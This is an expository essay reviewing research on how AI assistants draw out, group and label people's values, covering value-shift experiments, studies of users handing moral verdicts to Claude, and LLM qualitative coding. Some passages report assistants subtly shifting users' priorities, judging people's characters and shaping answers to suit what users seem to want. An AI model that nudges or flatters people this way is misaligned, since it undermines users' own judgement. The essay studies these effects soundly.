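The warning made most of the difference. Without it, four students in five looked over their lists and added nothing. Students given headings as well as the warning added slightly more objectives, but that difference could easily be chance. Across all six requests, students rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28), so they weren't just adding trivial objectives, even when the researchers asked for nine.

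"Anything else?" is therefore a weak question, though it is the one an assistant is most likely to ask. An assistant would probably do better to explain that most people miss about half of what matters to them on their first try, and then ask what else there is.

These experiments also complicate the case against supplied categories, because a heading can help someone remember a value even if it would be a poor name for it. An assistant that says "Your priorities are Family, Career, Financial security" replaces the person's words with its own. If it asks "Is there anything about your health, your friends or where you'd live that you haven't mentioned?", it also supplies three categories, but the person fills them in their own words and can leave any empty. Someone who replies "I'd have to find a new doctor, and mine knows my back" has remembered something that the original five headings didn't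 cover.

### When the conversation moves the priorities

Asking more questions gives a person more chances to remember their values, but it also gives the assistant's choice of topics more time to influence them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on whether this influence matters when the assistant isn't trying to persuade anyone.

In the study, 200 adults in the United States each worked through three real dilemmas that other people had posted on Reddit. One dilemma, close to the invented example, was whether to take a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay in a preferred city with a partner. For each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and then answered a questionnaire about their own values. They did the first and third tasks without AI. In the second, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with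 ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing, 50 with each. Each conversation ended after the participant had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed.

All three assistants were given the same instructions, which were to act as "a thinking partner" without recommending anything or advocating any values. The instructions didn't name any values. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth weighing. The remaining 50 participants, the control group, saw the same screen but couldn't reply. They read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The study therefore compares talking with an AI to reading AI-written text, not to using no AI.

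The questionnaire uses Schwartz's theory of basic values, which combines into four broad groups. Openness to change (OC) and self-enhancement (SE), which includes achievement, make up what the researchers call personal focus. Conservation (CO), which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence (ST), which is concern for others, make up social focus. Participants rated descriptions of people from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The researchers subtracted each person's average rating, so that someone who agrees with everything wouldn't appear to have different priorities, and calculated:

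$$\text{score} = \frac{4\,\text{OC} + 3\,\text{SE}}{7} - \frac{5\,\text{CO} + 5\,\text{ST}}{10}$$

The multipliers are the number of questions in each group. A score above zero means a person gives personal values more weight than social ones. To measure the effect of talking, the researchers took the change in score between the first and second tasks and subtracted the control group's change.

| Assistant | Shift toward personal focus | Effect size (*d*) |
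|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

The effect size is the shift divided by the standard deviation of starting scores, which was 0.84 points. By convention, these effects are small to medium, about as large as those in experiments that try to change people's values by naming or challenging them. All the groups began on the social side of zero, and the three that talked with an assistant crossed to the personal side. The shift had disappeared by the third task, when differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points and none was statistically significant.

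Higher scores for self-enhancement accounted for most of the movement. Participants' ratings for self-transcendence hardly changed, but they rated the other values higher, so concern for others took up a smaller share.

It isn't clear why this happened. Rahman and colleagues think the most likely source is the models' own leanings, since other research has found that models tend to express values typical of rich, Western societies. That would explain why three companies' assistants moved people in nearly the same direction. Participants also picked up some of their assistant's language. Their advice shared more words with their own conversation than with one somebody else had with the same model about the same dilemma. But how much they picked up didn't explain whose priorities moved. Another possibility is that people see more of the personal side of a dilemma when they think about it for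 longer. The groups that talked spent about four minutes longer on the second task than those that read, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the conversation.

If extra thinking caused the shift, calling it a distortion would be wrong. Someone who spends four more minutes on a stranger's job offer may notice that ambition is a respectable reason to move. The experiment shows that a list of priorities taken right after a conversation can differ from one taken after another task. It doesn't show that anyone's advice changed, because the researchers didn't score which option people recommended.

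Participants' opinions of the assistants did not reliably show whose priorities had shifted. They rated the assistant they had used on seven measures, including the quality of its answers, how likeable it was and how far they trusted it. They generally rated all three assistants and the fixed text favourably. Together the seven ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which could be due to chance in a group of 150. A weak link might still exist, but a user's report that a conversation was helpful is poor evidence of whether it changed their priorities.

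The experiment is hard to apply to people facing their own decisions, for two reasons. First, the dilemmas belonged to strangers. People may hold firmer views about their own mother than about somebody else's partner, which would make the shift smaller, or they may talk longer and disclose more, which could make it larger. Second, the experiment scored only four broad groups of values. A change from "my trade" to "career" probably wouldn't affect the scores, since both would count as personal focus, even though that change reversed the recommendation in the invented example.

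Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, or waiting and measuring them again afterwards. An assistant could start by asking people to list their values and say roughly which matter most, before discussing the options. If someone's priorities look different after a long talk about salaries, it could suggest they reconsider them the next day.

### When people ask for a verdict

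The assistants in that experiment had instructions to let participants make their own judgements. In ordinary use, people often ask an assistant to judge for them. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, using a language model to classify them so that researchers didn't have to read private chats. They put clarifying a person's values and distorting their value judgements on a single scale, based on how much of the judging the person handed to the assistant.

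| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps the person clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement |
| Mild | The person sometimes asks for the assistant's opinion on values but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | The person regularly relies on the assistant for value judgements, as in "tell me if I'm a good person" |
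| Severe | The person systematically hands over moral judgement, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance" |

The scale measures the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely reveals a person's original values. Severe cases were rare, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development. The 8% also includes conversations that might give people false beliefs or lead them to let the assistant act for them, such as by writing a message to a partner, so the figure for value judgements alone would be lower.

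In the riskier conversations about values, the assistant most often judged somebody's character (for instance, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic") or told the user what to do. Nearly all of these users had asked for a verdict, and few argued with it.

Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in the 1.5 million in which someone visibly made a value judgement that wasn't their own, but they could detect such a case only if the person said so in the same chat, for example by expressing regret. If the person in the invented example stopped mentioning the Sunday table because the assistant had stopped mentioning it, the transcript would contain no complaint and the case would go undetected.

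In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern reversed when there were signs, often a statement of regret, that someone had made a value judgement or taken an action against their own values. People seem to like being given an answer and to object only once they notice a problem. The evidence is limited because few users rate their conversations, a rating covers the whole chat, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Still, a company that trains its assistant mainly to earn approval has little reason to expect it to get better at drawing out people's values.

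The scale would also miss the change in people's priorities in the value-shift experiment, because an assistant that offers considerations and recommends nothing fits the description of "none" almost exactly. The low rates therefore show how often people hand over their judgement, but are little evidence of how often a conversation changes it.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their chat histories, looking for requests that treated the model as an authority on subjective personal questions. Participants underestimated how often they made such requests. After seeing the analysis, many were surprised and said they wanted to make fewer. An assistant therefore can't assume that a user who asks "should I take the job?" has decided to let it weigh the options. The user may just have typed the shortest version of the question.

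### Asking people or watching them choose

If people forget half of what they want and may change their minds while talking, an assistant might do better to look at their choices. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two as ways of instructing an AI.

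Their 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions describing how they liked to choose, with their earlier choices on the screen. Later they chose from 13 new pairs. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 either a participant's earlier choices or their written instructions and had it predict the new choices. It was right 74% of the time with the earlier choices, 71% with the instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions, as long as they weren't choices that nearly everybody would make the same way.

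A difference of three percentage points is less than half a choice in 13, so it is not a good reason to ignore what people say. It does suggest that they have trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the descriptions from the same choices and with the same guidance, predictions based on them were right 73% of the time. Its descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for participants' descriptions. An assistant may be able to help people describe preferences that they can act on but not easily express, if it works from things they have done.

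The better method also varied by person. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, written instructions for 28%, and the rest did equally well with either. Choices had the largest advantage among people whose decisions departed most from the standard economic model, perhaps because their preferences had more parts to explain. People had trouble telling which method suited them. Among those for whom one method was better, 56% picked it when asked, which is not reliably better than chance.

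Lotteries are an unusually good case for learning from choices, since all the relevant facts are on the screen and each decision resembles the last. Someone considering their first move away from home has not made a series of similar choices. Their past choices may also be misleading, because people choose under constraints. If the person in the invented example worked every Saturday for ten years to pay off a debt, an assistant could wrongly infer that they put work before family, and it would have to ask to find out about the debt.

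Other research suggests that the answer depends on how people describe what they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines whether people who called a quality important gave higher scores to answers that had more of it. It uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers, such as being factual or creative, mattered to them, and then scored answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100.

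That depended on how the researchers measured the quality. When they used features of the text, such as counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content, people's stated priorities made almost no difference to their scores. When they used other participants' opinions of how factual or creative each model was, the priorities made a small difference. People who said they valued factual answers did seem to prefer models that came across as factual, but not because of the features the researchers had counted.

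Answer length, which the survey hadn't asked about, influenced scores more than any other single factor. People's specific comments were more informative about this effect than their general priorities. Longer answers raised scores less among people who had asked for shorter ones in earlier conversations. Still, personal information of any kind improved the accuracy of predicting which answer someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people prefer in general improved it by 1.11.

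Rating a chatbot's answers is very different from deciding where to live, so these numbers don't carry over, but the distinction between abstract and concrete descriptions probably does. If someone says "family comes first", an assistant may be able to predict that they will favour the option they see as better for their family, but not what makes it better. It could be the distance from Mum, the hours of work or having Sundays free. The assistant could ask what an ordinary week would look like if they moved, and what they would miss. It could also ask about an actual choice, such as "When have you turned down money before, and why?" The person would then describe a past choice and explain it, so the assistant wouldn't have to guess their motive.

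### Which question to ask first

Based on their experiments, Bond and colleagues advise people to list their objectives without help first, and to use categories only afterwards. An assistant can follow this advice by starting with an open question, such as "What matters to you in this decision?", which gets the person's own headings before they have seen anyone else's. It can then give the warning about missing objectives and ask for more. Bond and colleagues suggest aiming to roughly double the list, so someone who starts with five objectives could try for ten. The assistant can offer headings last, to prompt the person about parts of life they haven't mentioned. Broad pairs, such as short-term and long-term or personal and professional, are useful here because they fit most decisions and suggest little about what the answer should be.

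Some people freeze when asked an open question, and for them it may be kinder to begin with headings. Headings don't seem to hurt recall much, since the students who started with them missed no more than those who started with blank lines. The drawback is that everything the person says is already sorted, and the experiments didn't test whether that changes how much weight people give each thing. An assistant that starts this way should at least include a heading for "other", as in the first two experiments. Sample answers are a worse way to help someone start, because they seem to narrow what people think of.

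Once there is a list, the assistant can ask why each item matters. Decision analysts distinguish a *fundamental objective*, which a person wants for its own sake in a given decision, from a *means objective*, which they want only because it helps them achieve something else. In an example from Bond and colleagues, one person studies only to get a pay rise, while another enjoys knowing things, so "increase my knowledge" is a means objective for the first and a fundamental one for the second. "Not owing anyone" may also be either, and an assistant can't tell which from the words alone. A repayment plan they trust might do almost as well as a higher salary for someone who wants to be free of debt so that they can sleep at night, but not for someone who hates owing money in itself.

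An assistant also has to decide when to ask and when to propose. Cheng and colleagues pair each way of treating a model as an oracle with an alternative. A person can ask the model to be an evaluator, which delivers a judgement, or a deliberator, which helps them reach their own. They can also ask it to be a decision-maker or a strategist, and a request for "a good place to start" calls for a strategist because it doesn't ask for one final answer. The deliberator is usually the better role for finding out what somebody values, since telling people what they ought to care about gives them little reason to say what they do care about.

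Still, proposals can draw out things that questions don't. Cheng and colleagues cite research on coin tosses which found that people's feelings about the result reflect what they already wanted. Even a mistaken proposal can draw out a person's values in this way. If an assistant says "it sounds as if you'd mind losing the trade more than missing the Sundays", the person may know at once that this is wrong, even if they couldn't have ranked the two when asked.

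Drawing out values this way depends on the person feeling free to disagree. Disagreeing with an assistant can be harder than disagreeing with a coin toss, which comes with no reasons and isn't affected by which way the person is leaning. An assistant gives specific, confident answers and may have shaped them to suit what the user seemed to want. It can make disagreement easier by offering two rival proposals or asking what is wrong with the one it has made.

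Questions can steer people too, so the order in which the assistant asks and proposes matters more than choosing only one of the two. If it collects the person's list and a rough ranking before it proposes anything, it has a record of what they said before it had much chance to influence them. Suppose they first ranked "my trade" highest and, half an hour later, put money first. The assistant can quote the earlier answer and ask what changed. They may say they had forgotten how much the debt to their brother keeps them awake, or they may decide that their first answer was right.

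## How language models form categories from what people say

Once a person has listed what matters to them, an assistant has to group the items and name each group. In a chat it does this within a single reply, so nobody can see how "looking after Mum", "the kids" and "the Sunday table" became "Family". Researchers who use language models to sort interviews and survey answers usually break the job into stages and record each one. Their studies are the best evidence on how models form categories, but most of them use interviews or posts from many people rather than one person's list. Categories that most of 600 employees share may not fit one person choosing between two cities. The studies can show whether a method tends to merge or split categories, but not how often an assistant gets one person's list wrong.

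### From statements to headings

Social scientists call labelling passages *coding* and each label a *code*. A *codebook* is a list of categories with definitions and rules for sorting text into them. A language model typically builds categories by reading passages, proposing labels, merging similar labels and assigning the rest of the material to the labels that remain. Each stage can make the final categories broader or narrower.

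Someone has to decide how much text the model treats as one passage. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026) had a model analyse Danish interviews about family life between the 1950s and 1970s, giving it two questions and their answers at a time. Shorter passages risked losing context, and with longer ones the model might overlook parts of the text. Passage length also affects how broad the labels are. If a model has to give one label to a long message about a mother, a debt and a job, the label must either be very broad or leave something out. If it reads one sentence at a time, it can label each topic separately, but it may miss that the person owes the money to the brother who looks after their mother.

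Many methods for proposing labels have the model compare each new passage with the labels it already has. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) applies such a method to election adverts. The model answers yes or no to whether an existing topic adequately describes the next group of adverts, and writes a new label only after a "no". This favours broad categories, because an old label only has to be adequate, even if a new one would be better. The result also depends on the order of reading, which was arbitrary in that study. Suppose a model reads the invented list from the top. It might label "looking after Mum" as "Family" and then find "Family" adequate for the kids and the Sunday table. If it read the Sunday table first, it might label that "Community", which doesn't fit Mum, and the person would end up with both headings.

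Merging leads more directly to broad categories. In *TopicMerge* (2026), a program finds groups that might belong together, and a model decides which to merge and writes a more abstract label for each merged group. The process repeats until a round produces no merges. "Looking after Mum" and "the kids" might first become "caring for family" and then, with the Sunday table, "home life". Even if each merge is reasonable given the one before, the final label can be very different from what the person typed.

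When assigning items to categories, a model usually puts an item that fits nowhere under the nearest heading, unless the method lets it set the item aside. Models seem better at assigning items than at proposing categories. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites a study in which Jennings and colleagues used transcripts about medical education. When GPT-4o applied a codebook that people had written, it agreed with them 96% of the time on average, or 0.71 on a scale that corrects for chance. When GPT-4 wrote its own codes, 31% matched the human ones, 26% were reasonable alternatives, and the researchers judged 42% unreasonable. Both models are old now, but the gap suggests that, for personal values, it is sensible for the person to name the headings and the assistant to sort later remarks under them.

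### How instructions set the number of categories

People often set the number of categories before the model reads the text. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), a researcher asked a model for a set number of sub-themes, close to the 13 in an earlier human analysis of the same interviews, then used a second prompt to group them into broader themes. A user who asks an assistant for "my top three" values also sets the number in advance.

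When the number of categories isn't set in advance, it can depend on the method used to form them. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) compared several ways of building categories with language models. One method produced many small groups, while another, TopicGPT, produced a few large ones, so language models don't always form broad categories.

The wording of the instructions also affects which categories a model forms. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) told models sorting posts from a relationship advice forum to use general labels, not ones specific to a single post. That rule makes sense for thousands of posts by strangers, but it would exclude a label such as "the Sunday table", which may mean something only to the person who wrote it.

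*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a target number of categories can shorten a list of values. The study used Claude models to read 308,210 conversations that called for subjective judgement and name the values in Claude's replies, in one to four words each. This produced 3,307 different labels, such as "healthy boundaries" and "historical accuracy". The labels describe values that Claude expressed, but the same grouping method would work on values that users hold.

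A program first turned each label into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings close together, and gathered neighbouring labels. A model then suggested broader headings, removed near-duplicates, assigned each label to a heading, and renamed the headings to suit their contents. Repeating this turned 3,307 labels into 266 groups, then 26, then five:

| Top-level group | Share of all the values expressed |
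|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% |
| Epistemic (about knowledge) | 22.2% |
| Social | 21.4% |
| Protective | 13.9% |
| Personal | 11.1% |

Someone could easily read this table as a discovery that Claude's values come in five kinds. But the researchers chose the number five in advance, along with the number of levels. Their algorithm shrinks the list by the same ratio at each step:

$$r = \sqrt[L-1]{T / B}$$

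Here $r$ is the number of categories at one level divided by the number at the level before it, $B$ is the number of original labels, $T$ is the number of top groups and $L$ is the number of levels. With 3,307 labels, five top groups and four levels, the ratio is about 0.115, which would give 380 groups, then 44, then five. The actual figures of 266 and 26 are lower, probably because the model removed near-duplicates. If the researchers had asked for eight top groups, Claude's values would have appeared to fall into about eight kinds.

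The lower levels keep distinctions that the top one loses. A reader who sees only the five top-level groups can't tell that they include "patient autonomy" in healthcare, "team autonomy" at work and "learner autonomy" in education, which are different values. To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues removed anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations. That was right for published research, but a value as personal as the Sunday table wouldn't have reached even the lowest level.

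### Eight models and the same interviews

Two models given the same instructions and material may still divide the material differently. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, tested this with 668 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted in one organisation on six topics, including employee engagement, AI training and how teams were getting on. The researchers cut the answers into 13,166 passages, almost all of 80 words or fewer.

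For each topic, eight models each read the same 15 randomly chosen interviews and wrote a codebook. The researchers allowed up to six categories with up to five subcodes each. They told the models to use as few well-separated codes as would cover the material and to avoid any code broad enough to cover most passages. The researchers added one code to every codebook for relevant remarks that fitted nothing else. Each model then used its own codebook to code every passage on that topic three times.

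| Model | Subcodes, on average | Passages that received a code | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 66% | 0.76 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.8 | 70% | 0.92 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 68% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 74% | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 75% | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 66% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 61% | 0.84 |

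GPT-4.1 used half of the subcodes the instructions allowed, and DeepSeek used five-sixths. More subcodes didn't reliably cover more of what people said, since DeepSeek's 25 covered less than Sonnet's 22.

In the interviews about teams, Opus divided remarks about workload into five subcodes: whether the load was sustainable overall, working hours, what drove the workload, protected time and recovery, and stress or energy. GPT-4.1 used three: how intense and sustainable the work was, how people prioritised and shared out tasks, and fragmentation and task switching. GPT-4.1 had no separate subcode for recovery, but it had one for task switching, which Opus lacked. If an employee said, "I'm in meetings all day, so I do my real work at night," the remark might count as a problem with working hours under Opus's subcodes and as a problem with fragmentation under GPT-4.1's. Both readings are fair,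 but a manager who saw only the first analysis might tell people to go home earlier, while one who saw only the second might cancel some meetings.

The models also differed on which codes they treated as matters of degree. For employee engagement, Haiku gave ordered levels, such as low to high, to 15 of its 16 subcodes, while DeepSeek gave them to none of its 27. A similar choice arises whenever an assistant scores options against someone's values. "Not owing anyone" could mean that a smaller debt is better or that any debt is unacceptable. An assistant that scores options from 0 to 100 without asking which is meant assumes the first.

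### Why consistency doesn't show that a grouping is right

The last column of the table is a standard measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between coders and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Since a passage can have several codes, Tamme and colleagues counted overlapping answers as partial agreement. If one run produced "working hours" and another produced "working hours" and "stress", they share one of the two codes, or half. The measure multiplies that half by two-thirds because one answer contains the other, giving a similarity of one-third and a disagreement of two-thirds.

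When the models applied their own codebooks, their agreement with themselves ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. To compare the models, the researchers had all eight apply the codebooks Opus had written. Agreement between models averaged about 0.69, ranging from 0.66 to 0.72 across the six topics. So even when models use the same headings and definitions, they disagree about what belongs under them.

A high consistency score suggests that a model isn't sorting at random, but the model can still be consistently wrong. It might put the Sunday table under "Family" in all three runs even if the person was thinking of their neighbours. The three runs share the same training, so they are likely to share the same mistakes. The measure also counts two runs as matching when both leave a passage without a code.

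Nobody in this study coded the interviews by hand, so the results can't show which codebook was best. Each model also wrote only one codebook per topic, so some of the difference in size may be chance. The consistency scores measure how steadily a model applies an existing codebook, so a model with a high score might still write different headings if it started again.

Human coders aren't perfectly consistent either. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-5 with human coders using the adjusted Rand index, another measure on which 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.61 against the humans for detailed codes and 0.54 for the broader themes built from them, while the human coders' own consistency was 0.68. GPT-5's agreement with the humans was therefore not much lower than the humans' own consistency, though the gap was larger for themes, which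 require deciding which codes belong together.

An assistant can ask its user what they meant, which a researcher with hundreds of respondents usually can't do. The user's answer is better evidence than any number of repeated runs. Trying a second model may still help, because seeing a different set of headings can help the user notice a choice they had missed.

### Whether models lean towards broad categories

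Several studies have found models lumping more than people do. In the Danish interviews, Jeldtoft and Yousef compared the model's themes with those of a human researcher who analysed the same 291 passages:

| | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of themes | 19 | 10 |
| Codes per theme, on average | 20.8 | 46.7 |
| Codes per theme, median | 18 | 29 |
| Codes in the largest theme | 54 | 148 |
| Codes in the smallest theme | 4 | 2 |

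The model sorted more codes in total, about 467 compared with 395, but that explains little of the gap. If it had spread them over 19 themes, the average would have been about 25 codes per theme. Some of its themes also contained codes that didn't fit their names, so someone reading only the names would get a wrong idea of what some people had said. "Impact of Feminist Movements" held 125 codes, including one for not taking part in the feminist activism of the 1980s. "Struggles in Education" included a code for limited access to healthcare for children.

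Jeldtoft and Yousef suspect that the procedure partly caused this result. The model wrote its first themes from a random batch of 12 codes, then took the remaining codes one at a time and either assigned each to an existing theme or set it aside. It considered new themes only after setting aside 20 codes. This strongly favored the early themes, whereas a person can review all the codes and start again. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they compared only one small model, Mistral 7B, with one human. A larger model given a person's whole list at once wouldn't face the same restriction, but a long conversation could reproduce it if the assistant keeps fitting new remarks under headings from its first reply.

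Hila and Hauser (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, found a similar tendency when the categories already existed. They asked ChatGPT to sort summaries of US Supreme Court cases into 21 policy areas and compared its answers with those of human coders. Without enough guidance, ChatGPT tended to choose the most general category that could apply. It used "Law and Crime" so often that the researchers told it to do so only when nothing else fitted. In batches of 50, its labels also became more generic somewhere between the 30th and 40th summary, though Hila and Hauser report noticing this decline rather than measuring it precisely.

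ChatGPT matched the human label 50% of the time with only a list of categories, 54% with worked examples and 55% with definitions. It reached 77.5% when the researchers had it identify the people and institutions involved and state the central issue before choosing a label. They had also corrected it on practice cases first, so the steps may not account for all of the improvement.

One of their cases shows why a model's explanation for its label should be treated with caution. A union had defied a court order while the government was running the coal mines. ChatGPT labeled the case "Labor" and gave a sensible reason. The human coders had chosen "Energy", and when a researcher pointed to the words "coal mines", ChatGPT switched to "Energy" and gave a sensible reason for that too. An assistant could probably defend "Career" and "my trade" equally well, so its explanation does little to help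 choose between them.

*Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) provides some evidence in the other direction. It compared six open models with human experts and found that the experts often made their codes needlessly complicated. The models did better than people on short, easy sentences but worse on difficult ones. The models' advantage may not extend to lists of values, because a short phrase can still be hard for anyone but its writer to understand. For example, someone can write just "the Sunday table" because they already know what they mean by it.

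### How models compress concepts

A tendency towards broad categories could come from how models represent words, as well as from prompts and procedures. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people's judgements, collected in psychology experiments in the 1970s, of how well 1,049 items fitted 34 everyday categories. For example, people regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin.

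The researchers took embeddings of these items from more than 40 models and used a program to sort them into clusters. The clusters matched the human categories much better than chance. But how close an item was to its category's name had little to do with how typical of the category people thought it was, with a correlation below 0.2 for most models.

Shani and colleagues then scored each set of categories on how well it balanced brevity against detail:

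$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \text{distortion}$$

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. A lower total means more efficient compression. For $N$ items in groups of size $g$, the first term is:

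$$I(X;C) = \log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum g \log_2 g$$

Keeping the five headings in the invented example separate gives $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. Merging the first three into "Family" reduces this to 1.37 bits, and putting all five under "What matters to me" reduces it to zero. Distortion rises with each merge because the items in the merged group are less alike.

The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these are more useful for flexible thinking. The method explains part of this result, though, because the clustering program minimizes the distance between words and the centre of their cluster, which is one of the two criteria in the score. The study also examined the embeddings of single words in open models, not the answers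 that assistants give, and it couldn't include closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.

The finding about typical members may matter more for personal values. For the person in the example, Mum is probably a central member of "Family" and the Sunday table a marginal one, as a penguin is among birds. The heading alone doesn't show this difference. An assistant could preserve it by writing "Family, and also the Sunday table, if that belongs here".

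### When a label contains a judgement

Categories can differ in whether they describe a situation as harmful, as well as in breadth. In the study of advice posts, six models proposed 930 labels, which Claude Sonnet 4 merged into 70 topics. Four of the six models then sorted 11,565 posts into those topics, and all four chose the same main topic for only 17.8% of the posts. Full agreement is hard to reach with 70 topics, some of them close in meaning, and van Nuenen had chosen all four models partly for their low cost, so none was among the most capable available. Even so, the disagreements were mostly between labels that described harm and labels that described the same situation neutrally.

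One post came from a 19-year-old woman whose boyfriend insisted that they spend every weekend with his family, although he knew that large groups made her severely anxious. GPT-4.1-nano labelled it a boundary violation. The other three labels were an imbalance of effort in the relationship, a family's disapproval of a partner, and family conflict. "Boundary violation" implies that the boyfriend has done something wrong, while "family conflict" leaves open whether anyone has. Even after hundreds of labels are merged, a model still has to choose which kind of label each post gets.

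The name of a category can also imply a judgement about a person's own values. An assistant could file "not owing anyone" under "Financial security", "Independence" or "Anxiety about debt". The first makes it a goal, the second a principle, and the third a problem that the person might need to get over. An assistant that used the third could reassure the person about debt and recommend a loan.

However, the label a model chooses doesn't reliably predict the advice it gives. Van Nuenen also had the four models reply to each post without seeing the labels, then counted words about leaving a relationship and words about staying. In 891 posts, all four models had chosen a label that described harm. Words about leaving made up 39% of the counted words in their replies to those posts, compared with 28% where no model had chosen such a label and 64% in the forum's top-voted comments on the same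 891 posts. The models could label a situation as harmful and still give much gentler advice than the forum did. The forum's voting rewards bluntness, so its comments aren't a standard for good advice, but the gap suggests that correcting a label may not be enough to change what an assistant recommends.

### Inferring a value from examples

When a person hasn't named a category, an assistant sometimes has to infer one from their past choices. The lottery experiment found that past choices can predict new ones slightly better than people's own descriptions do, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the assistant has identified the reason for a choice. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, all of whom happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant might conclude that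 the person wants family doctors and steer them away from a doctor in another specialty who explains things well.

Their benchmark deliberately shows a model a series of choices in which a value and a superficial feature always go together. For example, a user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The test then swaps the styles, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose the informal tool that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice. If it predicts the tool that avoids harm, it has followed the value rather than the style.

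Nine models followed the deeper value only 30% of the time overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Showing them 40 examples instead of five made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because they focused on the superficial features when reasoning. Explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%.

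These answers should not all count as mistakes, because the style predicted the user's choices in the examples exactly as well as the value did. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the design as a deliberate worst case, since a value and a superficial feature rarely coincide so perfectly in real life. The models, among them GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind current ones. They could match options to values accurately when the researchers named the values, so the difficulty seems to lie in working out which unnamed value explains a choice.

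Suppose the person in the invented example has turned down three promotions, each to an office job supervising other people. An assistant could infer that they dislike offices and recommend a supervisor's post on a building site, which would also take them away from their trade. The assistant could separate the two explanations by asking a question such as "Would you supervise if you could stay on site?", but not by collecting more examples of the same kind.

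## Merging categories without losing distinctions that matter

Merging two value categories makes sense when they cover the same concern, and people often list one concern more than once. They may use different words for the same thing, name a part alongside the whole, such as "the kids" and "family", or name a goal alongside a means of reaching it. For example, someone who lists "a higher salary" and "not owing anyone" may want the salary only to pay off a debt. An assistant should treat these three kinds of overlap differently, but it usually can't identify them from the headings alone.

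### Asking why something matters

Asking "Why does that matter to you?" separates objectives that are means from the fundamental ones they serve, which helps find overlaps. A summary of Ralph Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* recommends asking it once the list of objectives seems fairly complete. "It just does" is a good answer, because people often say that about things they want for their own sake.

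When people are asked why something matters to them, their first answer is often another means. Keeney (2013), in *Identifying, prioritizing, and using multiple objectives*, describes someone who worries about water running off farmland into lakes. They care about the runoff because it carries chemicals from fertiliser, about the chemicals because they pollute the lakes, and about the pollution because it affects drinking water, people's health and the fish. An assistant that stopped at "fewer chemicals" would have recorded a means and missed all three things the person wanted.

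Sometimes the answer names a broader category instead. In the book summary's example, preventing child casualties in car accidents matters because preventing human casualties in them matters. Protecting children is part of protecting people, not a means to it, because children are people. Keeney calls this an inclusion relationship. An assistant can list a part under its whole, and give it its own line if the options affect the parts differently. It should leave a means out of the comparison, because the table already includes its value under the end it serves.

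The blog post *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four questions by Clemen and Reilly that help to separate means-end relationships from part-whole relationships. "Why is that important?" leads from a means to its end, and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads back. "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" leads from a part to the whole, and "What do you mean by that?" leads from the whole to its parts.

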